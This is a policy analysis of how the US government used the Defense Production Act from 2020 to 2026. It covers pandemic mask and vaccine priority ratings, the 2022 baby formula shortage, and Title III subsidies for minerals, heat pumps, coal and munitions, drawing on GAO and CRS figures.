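Between April 15 and May 8, the government awarded 3M, Honeywell, O&M Halyard and Moldex-Metric a total of $278.7 million for five projects to expand N95 production. Once complete, the projects would add 822 million respirators a year. The awards came to about 34 cents per respirator of added annual capacity, roughly half the price the government was paying for a respirator.

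Only some of this money came through Title III. The Pentagon announced the first three awards, worth $133 million, and another $75 million for nasal swabs as Title III investments. It ultimately set aside only about $213 million of its Title III money for medical supplies, so the money for the two May N95 awards must have come from elsewhere, presumably from HHS. Most later projects were also funded outside Title III. GAO's 2021 report counted 60 projects to expand medical production through September 2021, worth about $3.1 billion. Only six of them, worth about $200 million, used the Act, and the other 54 relied on ordinary contracting powers.

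American N95 output rose about sixfold, from 46 million a month in March 2020 to 281 million by May 2021. By then domestic manufacturers could more than meet estimated US demand. Government-funded projects accounted for about a fifth of the increase, or a little over 50 million a month. Manufacturers paid for much of the rest. 3M, for example, had been increasing production since January 2020. HHS and FEMA had also placed rated orders for about 889 million respirators by September 2020, which gave companies another reason to expand.

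GAO interviewed six companies that had received federal money to expand. Five said the money let them expand faster than they could have alone, and three said they would not have invested without it. Companies that have just received federal money are likely to speak well of it, and GAO cautioned that its small sample does not represent the industry. Still, the three companies' answers are decent evidence that the subsidies added capacity rather than just paying for existing plans.

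Companies with rated orders also competed with each other for materials. N95s and ventilators both need meltblown fabric, a fine plastic mesh that traps particles. In the spring of 2020, more than ten companies with rated contracts were trying to buy it at once. Their ratings gave none of them priority over the others, so HHS had to help them find other suppliers and other ways of making the fabric. The government later invested $16 million in two fabric makers, Lydall and Hollingsworth & Vose, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden to Invoke Defense Production Act Strategically in Pandemic*. GAO dates those awards to May and June, after the awards for respirator production that would need the fabric.

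### Where the $1 billion went

The CARES Act gave the Pentagon $1 billion for purchases under the Act, more than Congress had given the Act's fund over the previous ten fiscal years combined. The money was to prevent, prepare for and respond to the coronavirus. On April 20, the Pentagon said it would put $750 million into health resources and $250 million into the defense industry. By the autumn, it had nearly reversed the split:

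| Use of the $1 billion | April 2020 plan | Plan GAO reported in November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical supplies | $750 million | $213 million |
| Defense industry | $250 million | $687 million |
| Loans for domestic medical production | – | $100 million |

The Pentagon justified the spending by saying that the pandemic had put defense suppliers in financial distress, mainly in aviation, space, shipbuilding and microelectronics. Congressional offices told the Congressional Research Service that some defense officials also believed the department alone could decide how to spend the money. The Act's fund is supposed to serve the whole government. But the Pentagon manages it and had the only standing Title III program, so it had been treating the fund as its own.

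There is a reasonable case for the Pentagon's choice. HHS had far more money for medical supplies and obligated about $8.4 billion to buy them and refill the stockpile. HHS and the Pentagon together planned to spend $1.5 billion on expanding medical production but had awarded only $637 million of it by the end of September, so a lack of money probably did not hold up mask production that summer.

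The case is weaker for items that had received almost nothing. By September, the government had awarded $22.4 million for domestic glove production, about a thirtieth of what the Pentagon was directing to the defense industry, and GAO listed no award for gowns. Officials could have looked for more projects to make such items before deciding that medical supplies needed only $213 million.

### Four employees and little data

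FEMA's office for the Act had only four full-time employees when the pandemic began, compared with more than 60 at the end of the Cold War, according to the agency's own review, *Pandemic Response to Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2021). Colleagues from elsewhere in FEMA and from other agencies brought the team to 30, but many of them had to learn the law first. FEMA was still better prepared than most civilian agencies because it had placed hundreds of rated orders after the 2017 hurricanes.

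Only three of HHS's 20 contracting officers had experience with Title I, and the department had offered no formal training in it. In August 2019, HHS finished Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises that simulated the spread of a new virus. Participants did not understand how the Act could help with medical shortages, so HHS recommended briefings and a study of how Titles III and VII might apply. In June 2020, its officials told GAO that they had not acted on those recommendations before the pandemic arrived.

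FEMA's rules also came late. The Act requires an agency with Title I powers to issue rules for using them. FEMA received its authority over medical supplies in late March, through Executive Order 13911, but did not publish its rules, *Emergency Management Priorities and Allocations System* (2020), until May 13. By then it had placed rated orders with 3M and restricted exports.

Three bodies had to review most requests to use the Act for medical supplies: a joint FEMA and HHS office, an interagency command group and the White House Coronavirus Task Force, which made the final decision. An expedited version of the review gave the task force one hour to object. The task force favored using the Act sparingly to limit disruption to private business. The head of the government's supply chain group explained to GAO that the pandemic had caught the government off guard and that it had been trying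 to catch up ever since.

FEMA admitted that neither it nor HHS understood the domestic supply chain at first. That changed only after they built a database from the records of the six largest medical distributors. Work on the database began in April and depended on signed agreements with the companies.

### Distribution by agreement

The government used similar agreements to direct supplies to the places that needed them most. Under Project Airbridge, FEMA arranged 249 flights between late March and the end of June to bring supplies from foreign factories, cutting the journey from more than a month by sea to about five days. In return, six distributors agreed to send at least half of the supplies to areas the government designated as hot spots. Four did, while Henry Schein sent 44 percent and Concordance Healthcare sent 48 percent.

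A more ambitious arrangement came too late to help much in 2020. On August 17, after more than three months of work, FEMA announced a voluntary agreement with manufacturers and distributors under section 708, a power it had never used before. More than 50 manufacturers, distributors and experts had joined by January 2021.

But the antitrust protection covers only what companies do under a detailed plan of action, and FEMA did not publish the plan for protective equipment until December 8, almost four months after the agreement. A draft agreement prepared before the pandemic could have saved most of that time. Officials told GAO that they could now set up an agreement faster.

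### Which shortages lasted and what might have eased them

By the end of September 2020, GAO had identified 43 rated contracts and expansion projects for medical supplies, initially worth about $3.9 billion. FEMA was still reporting shortages that month:

| Item | Open requests to FEMA, September 4 | Rated contracts by September 30 | Awards for domestic production by September 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
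| Medical N95s | 2.7 million | 12 | $278.7 million |
| Surgical masks | 15.8 million | 0 | $3.5 million |
| Nitrile gloves | 149.3 million | 0 | $22.4 million |
| Gowns | 8.8 million | 0 | 0 |

FEMA did not expect N95 supply to catch up with demand until January 2021. The open requests understate the shortages because they leave out hospitals that buy from distributors. They are also small compared with the 249 million N95s and 28.6 billion gloves that FEMA, HHS and private companies had delivered to states and localities by late September.

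Agencies used the Act mainly for the one item in the table that American factories could supply in quantity. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and Domestic PPE Production* described the Act's use as selective and uneven. By September, no rated contract covered surgical masks, gloves or gowns. During the winter wave, agencies rated contracts for vaccines, treatments and tests, but issued no new ratings for protective equipment.

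More ratings would probably have done little to relieve the shortages of gloves and gowns. A rated order to an American distributor would have moved imported gloves from one American buyer to another, and FEMA had no good way of knowing which buyer needed them more. Building factories would have addressed the cause, but slowly. Ten glove projects that the government began between May and September 2021 had completion dates as late as September 2024. One smaller project, awarded in July 2020, was supposed to add 225 million gloves by January, more than FEMA's whole backlog, so a few such awards in April might have helped by the autumn. But the 225 million was only a forecast, and in 2021 the country still imported almost all its nitrile gloves.

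Earlier subsidies would have helped more with N95s. The first awards came 75 days after Azar declared a public health emergency. If the government had made them on the day of the declaration and the projects had run at the same pace, supply might have caught up with demand between mid-October and mid-November, before the worst of the winter. The main obstacle was a lack of money. The first awards came 19 days after the CARES Act became law, so most of the possible gain depended on Trump asking Congress for funds in February, or on Congress offering them.

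The government could also have allocated masks and gloves within the United States, because Trump had already made the findings that section 101(b) requires. FEMA wrote that it could have controlled domestic supplies of key materials, but that it used Title I less because it was reluctant to disrupt private supply chains and did not understand them well enough. That caution was probably right in March, when allocating masks with poor information could have taken them from the hospitals that needed them most. It was less justified by the summer, when FEMA had the distributors' data.

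The Act offered a way to get such data earlier. The Commerce Department already had the power under section 705 to demand information, and Executive Order 13910 also gave that power to Azar to learn about the distribution of scarce supplies around the country. Officials could have used a survey to learn in February where the fabric, gloves and gowns came from and which of them would run out first. As of June 2020, the Commerce Department had completed only one assessment of health and medical resources, in 2011.

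## Vaccines and baby formula, 2020–2022

Officials hesitated to use the Act for masks but used it readily for vaccines. By the end of 2020, the government had given priority ratings to all six companies making COVID-19 vaccines for it. Pfizer had first refused a rating, then asked for one. In 2022, the Biden administration used the same Title I powers to address a baby formula shortage, but not until three months after the country's largest formula plant had closed. The ratings probably helped vaccine makers get scarce materials sooner. They did much less for formula, because the main problem was the plant closure.

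### The six vaccine contracts

HHS and the Defense Department ran Operation Warp Speed together. The program paid companies to set up production while they were still testing their vaccines, so the government bore much of the loss if a vaccine failed. Bown (2022), in *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act*, compiled the contracts and most of the dates on which the government rated them:

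| Company | Main 2020 contract | Rating added | Rating removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna | August 11 | September 8, 2020 | – |
| Novavax | July 6 | September 10, 2020 | June 4, 2021 |
| Johnson & Johnson | August 5 | September 21, 2020 | – |
| AstraZeneca | October 28 | October 28, 2020 | June 4, 2021 |
| Sanofi and GSK | July 30 | By the end of 2020 | June 4, 2021 |
| Pfizer and BioNTech | July 21 | December 22, 2020, with a second contract | – |

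The vaccine contracts carried the lower rating, DO. Pfizer's rating covered raw materials, consumables, repair parts and major assemblies. Vaccine makers needed, for example, filters and the disposable bags that line bioreactors, the tanks where they grow biological ingredients. GAO counted another 20 ratings through September 2021 for vaccine supplies such as syringes, vials and manufacturing equipment.

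As with the fabric for masks and ventilators, equal ratings did not determine who got a scarce filter first, so Defense Department logistics staff rationed some inputs themselves. The head of MilliporeSigma, a large supplier, said in January 2021 that his company was in nearly daily contact with "colonels and majors" and the vaccine makers about which needs to meet first. The ratings did help officials ration by showing them who was buying what from whom.

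Officials had less of that information about Pfizer. In July 2020, the company agreed to sell the government 100 million doses for $1.95 billion but would not sign a rated contract. It took less public money than the others before its vaccine was ready, and the government had no right to place an observer in its plants. Pfizer then struggled to get materials, perhaps because five competitors had priority over it. On December 14, three days after regulators authorized its vaccine, its chief executive publicly asked for help under the Act, and the company had a rating eight days later.

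Vaccine makers told GAO that the ratings helped them keep supplies steady. It is hard to estimate how many extra doses resulted. By the end of February 2021, American plants had supplied 55 million doses from Moderna, which had held a rating since September, and 48 million from Pfizer, which had lacked one for most of that time. This suggests a rating was not decisive for a company with Pfizer's resources. Pfizer used its own plants and freed capacity in them by moving production of other medicines to contractors. Moderna had never manufactured a commercial product and may have needed the help far more.

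Money probably mattered more than priority. Moderna's August contract paid $12.25 a dose, plus $3 if regulators authorized the vaccine by January 31, 2021. Priority alone gives a company little reason to build a production line for a vaccine that might fail. HHS's rules also let a supplier refuse rated orders beyond what it sold in the previous two years, according to Bown, which makes the power weak for a product less than two years old.

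### The change of administration

Biden had promised during the campaign to use the Act more aggressively. On January 20, 2021, he created the post of COVID-19 response coordinator through Executive Order 13987. The next day, in Executive Order 14001, he told agencies to assess shortages of medical supplies immediately, use the Act and other powers to fill them, and plan to make more of these supplies in the United States. Neither order required a particular company to do anything. On January 26, Biden announced "a full-scale, wartime effort" under the Act.

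The number of new ratings nevertheless fell. GAO counted 58 for all medical purposes between March and December 2020, and 15 in the first nine months of 2021. Of the 37 ratings for vaccines, treatments and vaccine supplies, the Trump administration placed 26 in 2020, with little publicity, before Biden announced his wartime effort. These counts don't reflect how broad each rating was, and by 2021 the most important contracts already had one.

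On February 5, the new administration extended Pfizer's rating to cover filling pumps and filtration units. Pfizer probably needed the extension because a company may not use an ordinary rating to buy production equipment unless HHS specifically allows it.

The government also brought in Merck, which had abandoned its own vaccine, to help Johnson & Johnson. Fortune (2021) reported that Johnson & Johnson had pledged 37 million doses by the end of March 2021 but had only 3.9 million ready when regulators authorized its vaccine. On March 2, Merck (2021) announced that the government would pay it up to $268.8 million to adapt its plants. The first $105 million came under the Act, which would also speed Merck's access to machinery and supplies such as single-use bags, according to Fierce Pharma's *Merck snares $268M BARDA funding to boost capacity for J&J COVID-19 vaccine*.

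The Merck plants came too late for the spring vaccination drive. Early reports suggested that one of them, in Pennsylvania, could start filling vials within two months, but it took seven. The other, in North Carolina, was supposed to make the vaccine itself but produced nothing in 2021. Emergent BioSolutions, the contractor making Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in the United States, had to stop production for four months over poor manufacturing practices. About 195 million doses reportedly went to waste because of contamination or expiry. Faster delivery of bags and machinery could not make up for the shutdown and wasted doses, or eliminate the months Merck needed to convert its plants.

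### Who had to wait

The clearest case of a customer losing its production slot involves Tepezza, a drug for thyroid eye disease. Its maker, Horizon, had an agreement with a contractor, Catalent, to fill vials of the drug in Indiana. In December 2020, Catalent had to break that agreement to bottle COVID-19 vaccines under rated orders, and Horizon announced a shortage. The Act shielded Catalent from damages, so Horizon and its patients bore the consequences.

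Nobody knows how many other contracts suppliers broke for the same reason. One vaccine maker warned GAO that ratings could reduce supplies of other lifesaving medicines, such as seasonal flu vaccine. Agencies eventually began checking for such effects before approving ratings. For instance, they discussed whether giving hospitals priority for oxygen would leave too little for water treatment plants.

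Some of this displacement would have happened without the Act. In *The Real Vaccine Procurement Problem*, Bollyky and Bown (2021) cite the German contractor IDT Biologika, which postponed work on an experimental dengue vaccine to bottle COVID-19 vaccines, though no such law required it to. Demand was so high that suppliers everywhere were choosing among customers, and the Act shifted that choice from the supplier to the government.

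The ban on charging more for rated orders may also have prolonged the shortages by weakening suppliers' incentive to expand. Bown, a trade economist, argues that the government should have paid suppliers directly to add capacity. It did so in some cases. In October 2020, it gave $32 million to Cytiva, which makes bioreactors and the nutrients used in them, but Bown considers that too little.

### The Serum Institute's complaint

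The loudest complaints came from India. The Serum Institute, the world's largest vaccine maker, was producing AstraZeneca's vaccine under the name Covishield and preparing to produce Novavax's. In March 2021, its chief executive, Adar Poonawalla, said the Act was keeping American bags and filters from his company, according to The Wire Science's *SII Warns of Vaccine Supply Hit With U.S. Banning Raw Materials Export*. On April 16, as a severe wave of infections spread through India, he publicly asked Biden to "lift the embargo". The Carnegie Endowment (2021) likewise blamed Biden's supply chain measures for leaving the institute "hamstrung". French President Emmanuel Macron and the German company CureVac made similar complaints.

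There was no embargo, and trade data later showed that American suppliers had continued to export. The complaint still had some basis, because a supplier with too few bags had to serve American vaccine makers first, and the delay might affect foreign customers almost as much as a ban.

The evidence suggests that the Act caused only a small part of India's trouble. ABEC, which supplied the institute with bioreactor bags, could not keep up with worldwide demand, and some customers reported waits of 10 to 12 months. Fortune (2021) noted that Poonawalla had told an Indian newspaper that the American measures had hurt production of Novavax's vaccine, but had not said whether they had affected AstraZeneca's. No regulator had yet authorized the Novavax vaccine. In 2021, the institute made 40 percent more doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine than American plants made of all COVID-19 vaccines combined.

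India's own export restrictions did more to keep those doses from other countries. From April through October 2021, the institute made more than 600 million doses and exported none, according to *The WTO and Vaccine Supply Chain Resilience during a Pandemic* (Bown, 2023). India also offered its manufacturers no subsidies until April 2021.

A better criticism is that the United States kept priority for vaccines it was not using. Novavax, AstraZeneca and Sanofi kept their priority ratings until June 2021, yet American regulators had authorized none of their vaccines by the end of that year. Keeping the ratings was sensible in 2020, when nobody knew which vaccines would work. But by February 2021, Pfizer and Moderna were delivering tens of millions of doses, and officials could have released some of the other companies' inputs. The Diplomat's *US Aids India's Vaccine Efforts Cleverly* (2021)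 reported that they did so in late April, when they sent India filters they had ordered for American production of AstraZeneca's vaccine. The government had probably used the Act to secure those filters, so the Act may have helped the institute in the end.

Publicity and secrecy both made the dispute worse. Accusations multiplied after the Biden administration announced Pfizer's wider rating in February, although the government had rated the main contracts months earlier. Because neither administration had published the full terms, foreign manufacturers could not tell which orders had displaced theirs, and those with other problems could easily blame the United States. On April 22, a State Department spokesperson, asked about the supposed export controls, defended the effort to vaccinate Americans. Four days later, Biden's supply coordinator, Tim Manning, explained that a priority rating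 was not an export ban.

The ratings may also have reduced production in the United States. Companies could use inputs bought under a rated contract only for the American government's order, and officials were slow to say when American plants could export. Bown argues that this uncertainty led Pfizer and Moderna to expand more in Europe. American plants made about 1 billion doses in 2021, while European plants made more than 2.5 billion. The Act was one of several reasons for that gap. The companies had also begun building European supply chains in 2020, partly with European money.

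### The formula shortage

On February 17, 2022, Abbott Nutrition recalled powdered formula from its plant in Sturgis, Michigan, after reports of bacterial infections in babies who had consumed its products. It also stopped production there. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received the first report of an infection in September 2021 and, in October, a complaint from a former employee that alleged poor cleaning and falsified records. The agency interviewed the former employee in December and began a new inspection on January 31.

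The plant was the largest in the country, and formula became steadily harder to find. In the week ending May 8, the out-of-stock rate reached 43 percent, according to Datasembly data reported in Straight Arrow News' *Biden admin invokes Defense Production Act to boost baby formula supply*. Members of Congress from both parties pressed Biden to act, and he invoked the Act on May 18, 90 days after the recall.

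President Biden signed a memorandum delegating authority to HHS, which did not yet place a new duty on any supplier. The White House's *President Biden Announces New Actions to Address Infant Formula Shortage* (2022) nonetheless described him as already "requiring suppliers" to serve formula makers first. The Agriculture Department had held authority over food since 2012, which may be why HHS needed a new delegation.

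HHS announced the first two authorizations on May 22. One let Abbott place priority orders for ingredients such as sugar and corn syrup. The other let its competitor Reckitt do the same for filters and other single-use products. The government used Title I to put one private company's order ahead of another's, though it was not buying the formula itself. The Act also permits this, as Levin told Congress.

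The ratings may have helped factories that were already running at full speed, but supplying sugar could not reopen a plant that Abbott had closed for safety reasons. Abbott and the FDA agreed on how to reopen it on May 16, two days before Biden invoked the Act. At the time of the invocation, SupplyChainBrain's *Biden Invokes Emergency Powers to Try to Ease Formula Shortage* (2022) already reported that the restart could soon ease the shortage.

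Imports were supposed to fill the gap until then. Biden also launched Operation Fly Formula, which brought formula from abroad on government-chartered aircraft. Its first two flights carried enough for 1.5 million eight-ounce bottles, according to the White House's *HHS Secretary Becerra Invokes Defense Production Act for Third Time*. At four bottles a day, that would feed about 12,500 babies for a month. By relaxing its rules, the FDA made possible a single plan to import enough formula from Australia for 27.5 million bottles, about 18 times as much as the two flights carried. Neither the flights nor the relaxed rules depended on priority ratings.

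The shortage worsened at first after the invocation. Datasembly's out-of-stock rate reached 74 percent in the week ending May 28, ten days later. Abbott restarted the plant on June 4, but flooding closed it again in mid-June. The company resumed making specialty formula there on July 1 and Similac, its main brand, only in late August. Stocks recovered gradually over the second half of the year, as imports arrived and factories produced more.

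Invoking the Act in February would therefore probably have achieved little by itself, though it might have helped Abbott's competitors increase production sooner. Relaxing import rules in February would have helped more, because foreign factories already had formula to sell and shipments could have started before the shelves emptied. The government could have taken either step before the shortage became a political crisis.

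### Requests, costs and results

Vaccine makers had more reason to want a priority rating than carmakers had to want a ventilator order. A rating on a government contract gave a vaccine maker access to materials it could not otherwise get, which is why Pfizer asked for one after first refusing it. With formula, the most visible pressure came from Congress and parents. This may explain why HHS could answer Pfizer's specific request in eight days, while the White House responded to the formula shortage only after it had become a national embarrassment.

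The vaccine and formula ratings also differed in how much they hurt other buyers. Vaccine ratings took specialized goods from other drug makers and foreign vaccine plants, which had few alternative suppliers. The formula ratings probably did other buyers little harm, because sugar and corn syrup are ordinary commodities with many producers. They also helped less, since a formula maker could usually find corn syrup without the government's help.

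The public could count vaccine doses within weeks of the first authorizations, but those doses came from contracts and investments made months earlier. For several weeks after Biden's announcement on baby formula, parents found less of it on store shelves.

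## Subsidies for energy, minerals and weapons, 2022–2026

Between 2022 and 2026, Presidents Biden and Trump used Title III subsidies for battery minerals, heat pumps, rare earths, coal plants, a gas pipeline and rocket motors. Few were responses to a sudden shortage like the one in baby formula.

GAO counted more than 2.5 million rated orders in fiscal years 2018 through 2024, compared with 222 Title III investments worth about $3.2 billion. But nearly all the ratings were for military goods, and the Defense Department puts one on every procurement contract. Presidents have used Title III more freely than rated orders for new purposes, partly because companies have little reason to complain about receiving a subsidy, whereas a rated order can force them to delay other customers' orders.

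### What the law requires and what a waiver removes

Suppose the Defense Department wants to give two graphite plants $40 million each. Section 303 of the Act, as it stands in the U.S. Code, normally requires four steps:

1. The president personally signs the required findings about graphite.
2. The president sends those findings to the House and Senate committees that oversee the Act.
3. The department notifies the committees that its total spending will pass $50 million, and waits 30 days. The limit applies to the whole graphite shortage, not to each plant, so the second award would exceed it.
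4. Congress passes a law allowing the higher total.

Congress has passed such laws before, raising the limit for radiation-hardened electronics to $106 million in 2002 and $200 million in 2003, and the limit for high-purity beryllium to $85 million in 2009. The earlier steps can be slow too. Defense officials told GAO that getting a presidential determination takes 6 to 12 months.

The president can waive all four steps during a declared emergency or after finding that a shortfall is severe enough, and nobody else has to approve that finding. In the graphite example, the president could skip the notices, the waiting period and the vote with one signature.

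A waiver removes most of Congress's control over what the money is for, but it provides no money itself and leaves some purchasing rules in place, including a ten-year limit on commitments. GAO counted four broad waivers from 2018 to 2024, covering COVID-19, supply chains, "adversarial aggression" and essential medicines. It evidently left out narrower waivers, including the ones Biden signed for batteries and heat pumps.

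### Battery minerals and heat pumps

On March 31, 2022, Biden found that mining and processing minerals for large batteries were essential to the national defense. The White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2022) named lithium, nickel, cobalt, graphite and manganese as examples. It directed the Defense Department to support feasibility studies, mine modernization and the recovery of minerals from waste, but it did not exempt any project from environmental permits.

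Some of the department's later mineral awards funded very early work that a mine needs but that does not itself produce minerals. In 2024, it gave two Canadian companies, Fortune and Lomiko, about $15 million, mainly for feasibility studies for cobalt and graphite projects, according to the Hudson Institute's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*.

On June 6, 2022, Biden signed determinations for five more groups of products: solar equipment, transformers and other grid components, heat pumps, insulation, and a group that included electrolyzers and fuel cells. The Department of Energy's *President Biden Invokes Defense Production Act to Accelerate Domestic Manufacturing* (2022) said the determinations would lower energy costs and strengthen national security. The heat pump determination (White House, 2022) repeats the findings in the statute almost word for word and gives no specific reason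 why manufacturers could not make enough heat pumps without help.

In August 2022, Congress provided $500 million for the Defense Production Act through the Inflation Reduction Act, and the Department of Energy got half of it for heat pumps. The department opened applications in April 2023 and announced its first selections, worth $169 million, on November 17, 529 days after Biden's determination. It selected four more projects, worth $84.7 million, in August 2024. Companies had to pay at least half of each project's cost.

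GAO's figures list no Title III awards from the department for the other four groups through the end of fiscal 2024, more than two years after Biden's June announcement.

Trump withdrew the determinations for solar equipment, electrolyzers, fuel cells and heat pumps in March 2025, according to PV Tech's *Trump rescinds Biden’s Defense Production Act support for solar manufacturing* (2025). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) described Biden's use of the Act as part of a "Green New Scam".

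The reversal left at least one large project in doubt. Mitsubishi Electric planned to spend $143 million converting a Kentucky factory to make heat pump compressors, with $50 million from the government. The company says more than 90 percent of compressors of this type come from China and other Asian countries, which is a stronger argument for the subsidy than any in Biden's determination. The company and the government were still negotiating terms in July 2024. CleanTechnica's *Trump Dumps On Heat Pumps, But They're Coming Anyways* (2025) found no information on whether the new administration would try to take the money back. The factory was due to open in 2027, so the company had to plan across a change of president.

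### Minerals and the stake in MP Materials

Trump shared Biden's interest in minerals. On March 20, 2025, he signed an order to increase American mineral production (Ballotpedia, *Executive Order*). The order invoked Title III and gave subsidy powers to the Development Finance Corporation, a federal agency that mainly finances projects abroad. Trump had given the agency similar powers in 2020 for the pandemic.

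The largest known deal followed in July. The Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, which mines rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets. The purchase positioned the department to become the company's largest shareholder. It was about 28 times the average Title III investment of the previous seven years and eight times the $50 million limit. The deal needed a waiver unless Congress had specifically authorized it.

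MP Materials told securities regulators that the department had invested under section 303. The section allows the president to "make provision" for purchases of industrial resources and the development of production capabilities, but it does not mention buying shares, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out. Buying shares could plausibly qualify because the company will use the money to develop production, but that reading would let the government become part owner of almost any company it could subsidize. Some members of Congress have cautiously supported the deal, others have asked for its legal basis, and a House bill would limit such stakes.

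Unlike grants, shares let taxpayers recover their money and perhaps make a profit if the company succeeds. But they also give the government a financial interest in a company that it regulates and may buy from, which could make it harder to treat the company's competitors fairly.

### Coal, gas and fuel in 2026

On April 20, 2026, Trump signed five energy determinations. They covered coal, petroleum, natural gas, the power grid and large-scale energy infrastructure, according to Akin Gump's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department of Energy Action* (2026). All five waived the usual requirements, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Invokes War Powers* (2026).

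The White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026) on coal makes the same three findings that Biden made for heat pumps, in nearly the same words. It gives somewhat more explanation, citing financing constraints, regulatory delays, expensive repairs and the electricity demand of artificial intelligence. It also relies on the national energy emergency that Trump had declared 15 months earlier.

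Much of the money came from $1 billion that Republicans had put in their July 2025 budget law for use under the Act. To comply with budget rules, they wrote no list of projects into the law, so the administration could choose. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described the first four projects below, and CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) reported the fifth:

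| Project | Announced in 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants | Before October | Up to $425 million |
| Coal export terminal in Oakland, California | Before October | Up to $75 million |
| Power lines for Appalachian Power | Mid-October | Up to $50 million |
| Constitution Pipeline, from Pennsylvania to New York | October 19 | $42 million |
| Gasoline and diesel production | October 22 | $150 million |

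In October, Vice President JD Vance also promised help for an oil refinery in Tyler, Texas, without naming a sum. He was in the state campaigning for a Republican in a close Senate race. The pipeline and power line announcements featured Republican House members who faced serious challengers the next month. The timing suggests the administration saw political value in the awards, but it doesn't prove that politics determined which projects got money. The pipeline, for instance, was already a central part of Trump's energy plans.

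Money may not have been the main obstacle to the pipeline. New York officials had opposed it for years, and the local congressman, Mike Lawler, said at the announcement that "we need to approve" it. The $42 million subsidy may help with construction, but it doesn't by itself settle the dispute over whether to build the pipeline.

The fuel money is small for its purpose. Americans use roughly 500 million gallons of gasoline and diesel a day, so $150 million equals about 30 cents a gallon for one day. Well-chosen refinery projects could have a longer effect, but probably not soon enough to help drivers that autumn. CBS News reported that experts were skeptical.

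### Weapons makers and antitrust law

For munitions, Trump also used section 708 of the Act, which involves no subsidy but allows voluntary agreements that give competitors antitrust protection. In a memorandum dated June 11, 2026, he found that limited capacity and fragile supply chains might pose "a direct threat to the national defense", as Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026) reported. The finding allowed the defense secretary to pursue such agreements.

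*Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (Roque, 2026) reports that Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of industrial policy, said the agreements would let companies work together and "essentially collude". His wording was unfortunate, but the idea is reasonable. Missile makers depend on scarce parts such as solid rocket motors and igniters, and if each company plans alone, several may unknowingly count on the same supplier's output. But competitors might also use the meetings to keep prices up or avoid expanding, so the government has to supervise them closely.

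These agreements are slow to start, and FEMA's pandemic agreement on medical supplies came too late to help much. Trump signed his finding before any comparable emergency in munitions supply, though the Pentagon was already trying to replace weapons it had used against Iran. Section 708 is permanent, so the agreements could continue if Congress let the subsidy powers expire in December.

The Pentagon also subsidized the same industry. It had made nine Title III investments worth $191 million in solid rocket motors since December 2024, according to The Center Square, a news service. These presumably include the $32.7 million that Edwards (2026) reported in May in *War Department Aims to Advance SRM Production With DPA Title III Investments*. The Center Square contrasted these grants with the Pentagon's demand that contractors pay for their own factory expansions. The two policies are easier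 to reconcile when the government pays only part of the cost. Companies contributed about 28 percent of the $4 billion spent on the Pentagon's Title III projects between fiscal years 2018 and 2024.

### How the funding grew

By Levin's figures, the Act's fund received an average of $95 million a year over fiscal years 2010 through 2019 and at least $733 million a year over the next six, nearly eight times as much.

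The Congressional Research Service gives a larger total of at least $13.1 billion for all activities under the Act since fiscal 2020. That figure is not directly comparable with the fund's $952 million for 2010 through 2019, because $10 billion of it was pandemic money that agencies could use under any title. The rest includes the CARES Act money and the $1 billion from 2025. The five laws that the Research Service lists by amount add up to $13.1 billion without annual defense appropriations, so the true total is probably higher.

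For fiscal 2027, the Defense Department requested $30.4 billion for the fund, about 32 times what it received in the decade before 2020. The request included $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions.

The department probably could not spend so much well. The Hudson Institute found that, at one point in fiscal 2025, officials had committed only about 18 percent of the $2 billion available. Until recently, a single Air Force office in Ohio handled all of the department's contracts under the Act. With 15 times as much money, the department would need many more people who can evaluate a chemical plant or a mine, or it would have to make much larger deals and scrutinize each one less.

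### Industrial policy under an emergency label

The determinations for heat pumps and coal support Grabow's criticism that the Act has become a general tool for subsidizing favored industries. Two presidents with opposite energy policies each declared a favored technology essential to the national defense, and the law provided no easy way to challenge either declaration.

Politicians in both parties have made similar complaints, usually about the other party's choices. When the Obama administration used the Act to help fund biofuels for the Navy, Republican Senator John McCain called it an "alarming departure from the traditional use of this authority". In February 2026, senior Democrats demanded answers about what they called the Trump administration's mining "spending spree".

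Supporters reply that the government has to build capacity before a crisis, because factories and mines take years to build. After the Korean War began, the United States roughly doubled its annual aluminum output, from 720,000 tons in 1950 to 1.5 million in 1954, but the fighting had ended in 1953. The pandemic's glove projects were similarly slow.

This is a strong argument for subsidies but a weak one for waiving Congress's role. Giving 30 days' notice adds little delay to a project that takes years. The Department of Energy took 17 months to choose its first heat pump projects, and Trump signed the coal determination 15 months after declaring an energy emergency. The requirement for an act of Congress is a more serious obstacle, because Congress might take years to approve a useful project or never vote on it. That could justify a faster vote or a higher limit, but not letting the president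 remove the limit whenever he finds a serious shortfall.

The argument also supports some projects better than others. Rare earths are a good candidate because a country that depends on foreign processing cannot replace it quickly in a war. The case for the Oakland terminal is much weaker because it is meant to export American coal. That might help allies or keep mines in business, but it is a poor way to relieve a coal shortage at home.

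### What the subsidies have produced

By November 2024, the Defense Department had completed 85 of the 222 investments that GAO counted. Another 130 were still under way, and seven had ended early or had no disclosed status. The department gave GAO results for 74 of the completed projects, but those results describe capacity during the contract, and that capacity may not last.

Whether subsidized capacity lasts depends largely on later demand. One company used Title III money to make swabs for COVID-19 tests, then closed a factory in late 2023 when demand collapsed. Another used it to make a part for military aircraft, and demand has risen by more than 40 percent since 2019. The swab factory may still have been worth the money, because the country needed swabs in 2020. But to have that capacity in the next pandemic, the government has to keep buying swabs or pay to keep a factory ready.

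The spending totals are also a weaker measure of new capacity than they seem. About $730 million of the $3.2 billion helped companies through financial trouble during the pandemic, which may have saved useful suppliers but is not the same as adding production. Missiles and munitions received $247 million, slightly less than heat pumps, though the Pentagon also pays for munitions through much larger budgets.

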